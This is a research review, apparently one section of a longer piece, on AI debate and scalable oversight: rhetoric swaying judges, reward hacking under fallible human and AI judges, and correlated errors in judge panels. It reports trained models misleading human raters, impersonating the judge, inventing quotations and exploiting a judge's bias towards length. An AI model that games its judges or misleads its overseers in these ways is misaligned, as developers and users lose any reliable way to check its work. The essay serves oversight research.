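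The researchers showed each debate to six language models and kept it only if its rhetorical technique moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and moved none the other way. If a debate failed, they generated another version. Because of this selection, an ordinary long-winded argument may well have less effect than these did. But training AI systems to win debates also selects for arguments that work, so debates like these may be the ones that matter for safety.

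A more serious problem with applying the study to debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it is that the opponent couldn't respond to the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the technique and kept the other side's speeches from the plain version. The opponent therefore couldn't point out a false choice, for example, although the second debater is there to catch such moves. The study shows that rhetoric can sway judges when it goes unchallenged, but not how much it would sway them after a good reply.

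The longer arguments also differed in substance, since they contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the four plain debates, 70.8 per cent of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker used rhetoric. Taken at face value, this would mean that rhetoric helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged the plain debates, so the difference may be noise.

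Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect of speaking order, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. They treat this as a bias towards whoever speaks first. However, the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the first two stories may have been easier. Separating the two explanations would require running the same debates with the order reversed.

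### How both results can be true

Debate can make people more accurate on average while leaving their verdicts open to manipulation. For example, judges might pick the honest side 58 per cent of the time when both sides argue plainly, and rhetoric might shift their verdicts by nine points toward the side that uses it. They would then be right 67 per cent of the time if only the honest side used rhetoric, and 49 per cent if only the dishonest side did. If the two cases were equally common, average accuracy would still be 58 per cent, and an experiment that reported only the average would make debate look successful.

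These figures combine two quite different tasks, so they are only an illustration, but they show why it matters who uses the rhetoric. An AI defending a false answer has fewer good facts, so it has more to gain from presentation. At 49 per cent the error has also become systematic, so adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help.

The detective debates may exaggerate the danger, because the judges had little besides rhetoric to judge by. They were right only about 52 per cent of the time overall, and did no better in the plain debates than in the others. The truth was hard to see because the researchers had chosen, as the innocent suspect, the one that readers of the original story suspected most. Someone who can't tell which case is stronger may fall back on which sounds stronger. Rhetoric would presumably matter less in a debate with an obvious, checkable contradiction.

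In one of the stories, a guest at a party has stolen a diamond necklace, and her pointed heels have left dents in the carpet. The debater accusing an innocent colonel can point to his baggy suit, whose large pockets could hold a necklace. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. Both sides had mentioned true facts, and the hard part for judges was seeing which one settled the question. Telling them to concentrate on physical evidence wouldn't solve this in general, because in another story, about a missing quarterback, judges who did so were right slightly less often than those who didn't.

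Judges were also poor at noticing the rhetoric. About 55 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49 per cent of those who read a plain one. The 88 people who correctly named the side using a technique were less likely to have sided with it (48 against 63 per cent). Noticing rhetoric may protect people from it, but they answered after giving their verdicts, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. These 88 people were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

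Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in the science debates than in the detective debates. In the science debates, judgements made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right about 74 per cent of the time, which suggests that a developer could keep the confident verdicts and discard the rest. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and people were somewhat more likely to side with the rhetoric when they were more confident. Confidence seems to be useful when the debate has given people real evidence, but a judge's confidence rating doesn't show whether it has.

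### What debate has to beat

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the adviser in these experiments argues for whichever answer the experimenters assign, so someone who always believes it will do no better than chance. An ordinary AI assistant tries to give the right answer and usually succeeds. When Carro and colleagues put their questions to several language models without any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent. A person who accepted either model's answer would have done far better than the people who read a debate.

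That comparison is a little unfair, because debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the AI to answer honestly. But a modest improvement over people's own beliefs isn't enough to recommend debate for questions that a trustworthy model already answers well. The case for debate depends on harder questions, or on models that have a reason to mislead.

Using a weaker AI as the judge doesn't clearly avoid the problem. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Rahman and colleagues had more success when they instructed AI judges to take on the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people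 themselves.

A model may do badly as a judge partly because it already knew the answer, so a skilled argument for the false side could only make its judgment worse. People face the same risk on subjects they know well. Debate seems most likely to help a judge who lacks a fact that an honest debater can supply, and who can recognise its importance.

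## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy a fallible judge?

Most of the debate experiments measured how often a judge picks the right side when the arguments are fixed. During training, however, the AI keeps changing its answers to win better verdicts. If a judge has a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, training will reward answers that exploit it. The damage therefore depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on whether the errors follow a pattern.

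Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn to predict their errors. If it then maximised those ratings, it would seek out the cases where people err in its favour. He concludes that a system that did both perfectly would kill its operators. In a dialogue by Zack Davis, an optimistic character called Simplicia objects that neural networks cope well with bad data, and can learn to read handwritten digits even when wrong labels vastly outnumber right ones. Simplicia asks why biased ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than slightly worse performance.

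### Why networks can learn from bad labels

Simplicia's objection rests on a real result. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At that level, only about 11 in 101 labels were right, compared with about ten by pure chance. The best network still classified 91 per cent of new digits correctly.

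Random labels do little harm because they mostly cancel out. With 20 random labels for each correct one, a picture of a 7 gets on average three labels of "7" and two of every other digit. "7" is still the most common label, so a network with enough examples will learn it, though it needs more examples as the noise grows. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

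Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured one wrong digit over the others. The networks stayed accurate until that digit was about as common a label as the right one. The result therefore requires the right label to be the most common, and biased raters can violate that condition. If labellers consistently read a 7 with a bar through its stem as a 4, the network would learn to do the same, and more data from them would only reinforce the mistake.

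The noise in these experiments was also unusually harmless. The wrong label could depend on which digit a picture showed, but not on anything else in the picture, so the experiments didn't test the equivalent of a rater who misjudges every long answer. Nobody searched for pictures that the finished network would misread, either. Rolnick and colleagues assume that the errors don't come from an adversary, and they note that networks are very brittle against errors that do. RLHF comes close to supplying an adversary, since it searches for outputs that score well. The label-noise result is reassuring about careless raters, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky's argument.

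### Choosing the best of 100 answers

A small calculation shows the effect of choosing answers by a biased score. Suppose an AI writes 100 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is true quality plus a bonus for length. The bonus is unrelated to quality but varies just as much.

If the score measured quality alone, the best of 100 answers would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Adding the length bonus raises the standard deviation of the scores to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the winning score is about 1.41 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 above average. Quality and length contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of the 3.5 gain the developer sees, about 1.8, is an improvement in quality.

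In this example, averaging over 25 raters almost removes independent errors of the same size, but leaves a shared liking for length untouched.

| How the developer scores the answers | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One rater with random errors | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of 25 raters with independent random errors | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| One rater who favours length | 3.5 | 1.8 |
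| Average of 25 raters who all favour length | 3.5 | 1.8 |

With a single rater, the random error and the bias do equal damage, so a developer who measured only the size of the error could not tell them apart.

Selecting by the biased score still gives the developer a better answer than average. The true gain in this example is always 2.5 times the correlation between score and quality, which is about 0.71 with this bonus, so selection makes answers worse only if that correlation is negative. Suppose the bonus varies twice as much as quality, and longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.6 between bonus and quality. The winning answer would then score about 4 of quality's standard deviations above average, but its true quality would be about 0.3 standard deviations below average.

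Picking from 100 existing answers is also a more limited search than training, which can lead an AI to produce answers it would almost never have written before. A score that tracks quality among ordinary answers may not track it among these. In 2017, researchers used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work well.

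Simplicia replies that developers of language models start from a system that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and limit how far further training can change it. A 2020 experiment on summarising by Stiennon and colleagues shows why the limit matters. As they loosened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but readers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Simplicia and Yudkowsky could both accept that training against a flawed score helps up to a point, and still disagree about how far developers will go and whether anyone will notice when the results start getting worse.

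### When the judges are people

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, was an early example of a model learning its raters' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But when Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could mislead people, they instructed it to. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would lead a model to mislead people without being told to.

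They trained fairly small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because the students who would judge the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

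| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, and they were also harder to read. Wen and colleagues tried to catch them with a detector based on the model's internal activity. A similar method had spotted planted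 faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance here. This weakens the hope that overseers could practise on planted faults and then recognise natural ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. It cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward models weren't given the stories. So the model had no way to learn to be right, and the reward models could score only how convincing an argument sounded. They reran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer language model, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement.

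This undermines the claim that standard RLHF produces the effect, at least for the stories. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept the general worry, and say training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. The original study's first author told them that its reward models lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had lacked it too. That does little to show that the experiment reflects good practice. But an overseer who can't check an answer is in much the same position as those reward models, so the story results may still be a fair warning about questions outside the overseer's knowledge.

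### A strong model and a weak AI judge

People are too slow to judge every answer in a long training run, so developers increasingly use an AI as the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

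In the basic version, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight separate verdicts in its favour, which reduces the judge's random errors but not its habitual ones. Accuracy rose to 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to write with authority, to claim that problems were flawed and, above all, to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

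In the debate version, the same model played a critic called Bob, who read Alice's solution and attacked it before the judge gave a verdict. Bob received whatever share of the reward Alice didn't. As training continued, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy held up after peaking at 74.7 per cent. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3 per cent.

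The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from only three training runs without debate, four with it and one on the true answers. The steadier accuracy under debate matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the peak. Slower learning may explain some of the steadiness, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on Bob. But contests between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had largely stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Alice never developed the tricks seen in the basic version to the same extent.

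The result also depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Accuracy collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will normally end with the players hacking the judge. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, in which case the limit rules out a good objection along with the padding.

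Telling Bob to be honest didn't work. The standard prompt described Bob as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. By the end, Bob rarely conceded and behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They are less happy that the critiques mixed real objections with capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

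A weaker judge made the bluffing worse. When the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more accurate, and Alice's solutions became nearly as accurate as with the normal judge. A right of reply, which nobody had in the detective-story experiment, does seem to help, although Alice used it partly to write in capitals and make accusations of its own.

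Kenton and colleagues also tried asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as raters usually do in RLHF. In this preliminary test, the model learned to hack the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

They suggest that hacking is so easy to learn because a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, whereas the mathematical skill needed varies from problem to problem. As evidence, they report that cutting the training data to a fifth hurt performance on new problems more for a model learning from true answers than for one learning to please the judge. This fits Yudkowsky's point that errors are regular and predictable, since a model needs to learn little to exploit a regular error everywhere.

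### When the critic wins

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training went less well. The model solving the problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by attacking good solutions with spurious objections in strong, emotive language. The judge increasingly rejected those solutions.

The solver could keep improving while the critic judging it got worse, plausibly because the critic was harsh about nearly everything. Taking ten marks off every answer makes the marks wrong but leaves the best answer on top, and training depends on which answers score higher than others. The most harmful errors are those that raise some answers above others for a bad reason. Even so, the verdicts themselves would be unreliable for a developer who wanted to use them to decide, for example, whether a solution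 was safe to rely on.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this led Wells's team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. The two experiments also used different models and debate rules, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Using a critic to label answers

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether a critic helps a weak AI judge label a stronger AI's answers correctly. They did not study training. Their critic was free to agree with the answer. They compared debate with consultancy, but let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

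*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports results for five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 8 to 11 percentage points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. That is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it.

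Two cases from an earlier version of the follow-up show why a critic's correct objection sometimes helped the judge and sometimes didn't. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, with a given total size for its branches. The judge tried the supplied examples and accepted a faulty program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points can't have a total below five. The judge then tried a total of three, found that the program treated it as possible, and rejected the program. In the other case, the critic objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and dismissed the objection.

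Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. As a judge, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model checked much less often when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, checking appeared in 67 to 82 per cent of those reached without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent of those reached with one.

The follow-up added mathematics problems, which brought the successes to five out of eight pairings. One of the new successes is doubtful, because a judge who saw only the answer did as well as one who read the debate. Hearing the consultant's defence made the judge worse, and debate only avoided that harm. Elasky and colleagues also suspected that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The judges did much worse where the critic was wrong, although those questions were probably also harder.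 If a judge mostly copies the critic, a model trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to get past the critic by exploiting the critic's habitual errors.

### From AI judges to human ones

All the judges in these 2026 experiments were language models, and human judges may have different weaknesses. A person would presumably notice a solution claiming that the judge is convinced, and could complain to the developers, who could change the rules. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had no such option. The word limits suited one model's bias towards length, and a human judge might need longer or shorter critiques. People also get tired, and they can't give eight verdicts on each of thousands of solutions.

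The arithmetic of selection applies to any judge, since it doesn't depend on who or what gives the score. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that an AI trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Human judges have flaws that an AI could find in this way, and many of them are susceptible to rhetoric, for example.

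In practice, training usually relies on a reward model or an AI judge in place of people, which makes these experiments more relevant to human oversight than they might seem. Wen and colleagues point out that when a model exploits a flaw that only the stand-in has, people can see that the output is bad and reject it. Alice's impersonations probably exploit a flaw of this kind. A flaw that the stand-in learned from people is more dangerous, because the people who check the output have it too.

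Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose that people design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while the AI judge decides individual cases. That is a sensible use of limited human attention, but an auditor who is also swayed by a confident tone will approve the answers that used it to win over the judge.

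## Can an oversight procedure tolerate human error?

Developers could use an oversight procedure that gives the right result as long as human mistakes are rare enough, rather than trying to eliminate the mistakes or adding more human checkers, who may make the same ones. Error-correcting computer memory works this way. Bits occasionally flip by accident, and the memory stores enough extra bits to correct them if not too many flip at once.

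The mathematical results on debate assume that the judge never errs, so AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among debate's requirements. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make oversight work even when people are sometimes wrong.

### Letting the critic overrule people

Irving treats the human judge as an oracle, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but can't look inside. The oracle, written H : X → ΔY, takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the set Y of possible answers, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way.

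Debate is a shortcut for a much larger procedure, which would break a problem into smaller and smaller parts and ask a person about each of the smallest ones. Asking each question enough times would remove random errors, but avoiding a systematic error requires reaching the conclusion through different questions.

Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody needs to know which questions H gets wrong.

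One AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. Whenever the human answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob can replace that answer with any other. The only limit is that the rejected questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

This protects against human error because Bob can replace as many answers as people get wrong. If Alice defends a false statement by relying on those wrong answers, Bob can correct them all. But he can also replace correct answers, so Alice can win with a true statement only if she has an argument that holds whichever ε-fraction of the answers he replaces.

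Suppose that there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and that ε is 1 per cent. Bob can then reject any 100 of them. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob rejects that question and wins. Now suppose that 300 separate questions bear on the statement, that people would answer all of them in Alice's favour, and that she needs only a majority. Bob can reject at most 100, leaving 200 in her favour, so Alice wins.

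Irving's result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can handle only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently, and Irving suspects, without much confidence, that something useful would still hold under this restriction. Bob must also commit to a set of rejections, but a full list would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up, resetting Cliff every time so that the answers stay consistent. The developer can then draw random questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy before the debate began, and Irving doesn't yet see how to avoid that.

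### Questions that people don't normally face

The error rate ε depends on the distribution of questions, μ. This could be the distribution that people ordinarily get or the one that trained debaters end up putting to them, and Irving points out that the two may be very different. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions, the debaters could steer every debate into that 1 per cent, and people would then be wrong every time. A debater trained to win has an incentive to find the questions that people get wrong, whereas accidental errors in computer memory occur regardless of how much damage they would do.

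Suppose the developer sets Bob's allowance at 1 per cent of the questions that debates reach. If people are wrong about nearly all of those questions, that is far too little. If the allowance is instead 1 per cent of ordinary questions, Bob can reject the whole troublesome region, so Alice can't win by exploiting it. But the questions that matter for AI safety may also be a tiny and unusual part of what people ordinarily think about. Bob could then reject all of those too, and Alice couldn't win even with a sound argument.

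Developers can find out which questions debates reach by running the trained debaters and recording what they ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. For both kinds of question, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε is an assumption that needs evidence.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment. Many of the questions that matter have no answer key to check people's answers against.

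Irving gave two replies. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and a developer who knows μ can get some idea of ε by comparing ordinary judges with that team. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the procedure stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admits this "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the procedure can allow for while remaining useful, but not how much error people make. If the highest workable ε is 2 per cent and people are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the tuning wouldn't reveal this.

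Wei Dai also asked what sort of question has an argument that can survive an ε-fraction of errors, and gave a discouraging analogy. In it, the human is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do in general. Alice and Bob are debating whether one particular program stops. Only a minute fraction of all possible programs behave in ways that bear on that question, so Bob can reject the oracle's answers about all of them and stay well within the error allowance. Alice loses unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

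The same thing happens in the example with 10,000 questions if the number of possible questions rises to a million. Bob can then reject 10,000 of them, so Alice's 300 lines of evidence are no use. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and noted that it assumes Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question under debate. The version with Cliff fits that assumption, because the developer freezes Bob only after the question has been raised. Irving's replies addressed the size of ε but not the analogy.

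A narrower μ would let Alice prove more. If ε covered only questions about, say, the security of one piece of software, Bob couldn't fill that subject with the errors allowed across a wider range of questions. But people would then have to be right about 99 per cent of questions on that subject, which is a much stronger claim, and harder to believe, than being right about 99 per cent of questions in general.

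### Panels of judges

A developer who can't find people with a low enough error rate could try combining several people's verdicts. Adding independent reviewers raises overall accuracy when each is right at least half the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, calls this the Condorcet jury theorem, and the 101 raters in the earlier example illustrate it. A panel of five is right 68 per cent of the time if its members are each right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent if they are each right 40 per cent of the time. The shift towards rhetoric that Liu and colleagues found would lower the accuracy of a judge who was right half the time to about 41 per cent, and that of a panel of five such judges to about 34 per cent.

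Judges who read the same debate are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, so that 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the judges always go wrong together. The variance of the share of the panel that is wrong is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With independent errors, this falls towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρε(1 − ε). Dividing K by 1 + (K − 1)ρ gives the number of independent judges whose error share would vary just as much. For ε = 0.3:

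| Judges | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent judges if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.126 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.109 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 0.002 | 0.106 | 2.0 |

Going from one judge to five helps, but the next 96 add almost nothing. How often the majority is wrong depends on how the correlation arises. One way to get ρ = 0.5 is for all the judges to share one hunch on half the questions and judge independently on the other half. If the shared hunch and the independent judgments are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 23 per cent of the time on a panel of five and about 16 per cent on a panel of 25. No panel, however large, would get below 15 per cent.

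Researchers have measured these correlations mostly in panels of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at about 3.5 independent judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.6, although the panel still beat each of its members. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a model from a new family added more than another from a family already on the panel. In *SLMJURY* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava combined their best small models in groups of three, and the majority vote improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

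People's errors may be less correlated than those of AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues suspect that AI systems' outputs are more alike than people's because the systems share training data, methods and sometimes the same underlying model. But people also share misconceptions. For example, averaging the judgements of Goldberg's 29 clinicians hardly improved the weights they gave to the test scores.

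Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were all right on 290 questions and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers courts that somebody in power has forced to agree, and argues that the best defence is to treat unanimity as a sign of interference and not convict on it. An AI that had found a weakness shared by every judge would also win unanimous verdicts. Rejecting every unanimous verdict would be wasteful, since most of the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were right, but unanimity on a question that normally divides people would be a good reason to look again.

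### When the evidence fails together

Asking several different questions about the same claim has the same problem as asking several judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) studies a form of debate in which one AI breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. One way to make this form of debate reliable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them.

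A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens if the pieces of evidence in a debate depend on the same flawed assumption. If 20 medical studies all used one instrument that fails on 10 per cent of claims, the majority of the studies is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, and so is the majority of 200 such studies. Checking any one study wouldn't reveal the problem, because its error rate is the expected 10 per cent. Someone would have to compare the studies' errors with one another. The note therefore suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates by the same AI, but a patient AI might behave well until it had built up a good record. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may not work for alignment research, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

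Irving's rule has an advantage here because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. Bob can reject every question affected by the faulty instrument, as long as together they fall within his allowance. A panel can reduce random errors before the debate begins, and Bob's allowance can cover some of the errors the judges share. The combination still fails if the shared errors affect more than a fraction ε of the questions.

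### Voting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues tested panels on the science and technology debates described earlier. After collecting verdicts from 216 people, they sorted them into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and combined each panel's verdicts. The members never met. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

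These figures compare group votes before and after the debate, so most of the improvement comes from the debate. Individual members improved by about 13 percentage points, since 19.9 per cent of them switched to the true statement and 6.9 per cent to the false one. A better measure of what voting added is the difference between the groups' final accuracy and that of individuals, who were right 58.6 per cent of the time after debates. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly what the equal votes achieved. This is consistent with people's errors being fairly independent, but with only 72 groups, the true accuracy of equal voting could be anywhere from about 51 to 74 per cent.

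Voting helped less when most members of a group began with the same false belief. Confidence-weighted voting raised these groups' accuracy from 19.4 to 44.4 per cent, so they still chose the false statement more often than not. Groups in which most members began with a true belief reached 86.1 per cent.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. The 127 people who discussed a debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

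The same researchers instructed some AI judges to start from a true belief about a debate's topic and others from a false one, then watched them discuss the debate. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different backgrounds, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often.

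| AI panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the different models or the different backgrounds made the mixed panels better. The judges were playing assigned roles, and some may have kept a false belief because their instructions told them to hold it. These results don't show that people who are right tend to give in.

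Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues' account of their argument, a varied jury could reduce the danger, but a jury with a shared bias would still make the mistake however many members it had. They also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find, as well as doing well on average. Carro and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose the statements themselves and the debaters couldn't look for ones that a whole jury would get wrong.

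### What researchers would have to measure

Voudouris and colleagues include biased judgement and the limits of people's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision that need study. Irving's guarantee requires numbers for both, beginning with people's error rate on the questions that trained debaters put to them. Researchers could record those questions and check people's answers to a random sample. If all 300 answers in a sample were correct, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. They would need a new sample after each substantial round of training, because the debaters might have found new weaknesses.

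Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, notes that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation in particular may push their errors in a predictable direction. An error rate measured with rested volunteers and honest questions could therefore be much too low. A fairer test would train an AI to find questions that people get wrong, then measure how often people err on those questions.

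To study panels, researchers would need to give many people the same questions and record which people make the same mistakes. It would be especially useful to know which differences between people make their errors less alike. Engineers from five countries might share more mistakes about software than an engineer, an accountant and a nurse would, but the engineers might also make far fewer mistakes.

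All of these measurements need a source of correct answers. The larger, better-informed team that Irving suggests would catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5 per cent of questions and the team makes the same mistake on three-fifths of those, the measured error rate will be 2 per cent. Researchers could look for this problem using questions that seemed hard at first but that a proof or an experiment later settled. They could count the mistakes that the judges and the team shared, and check whether that number rose as the questions got harder.

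## Do human ratings record values that people already hold?

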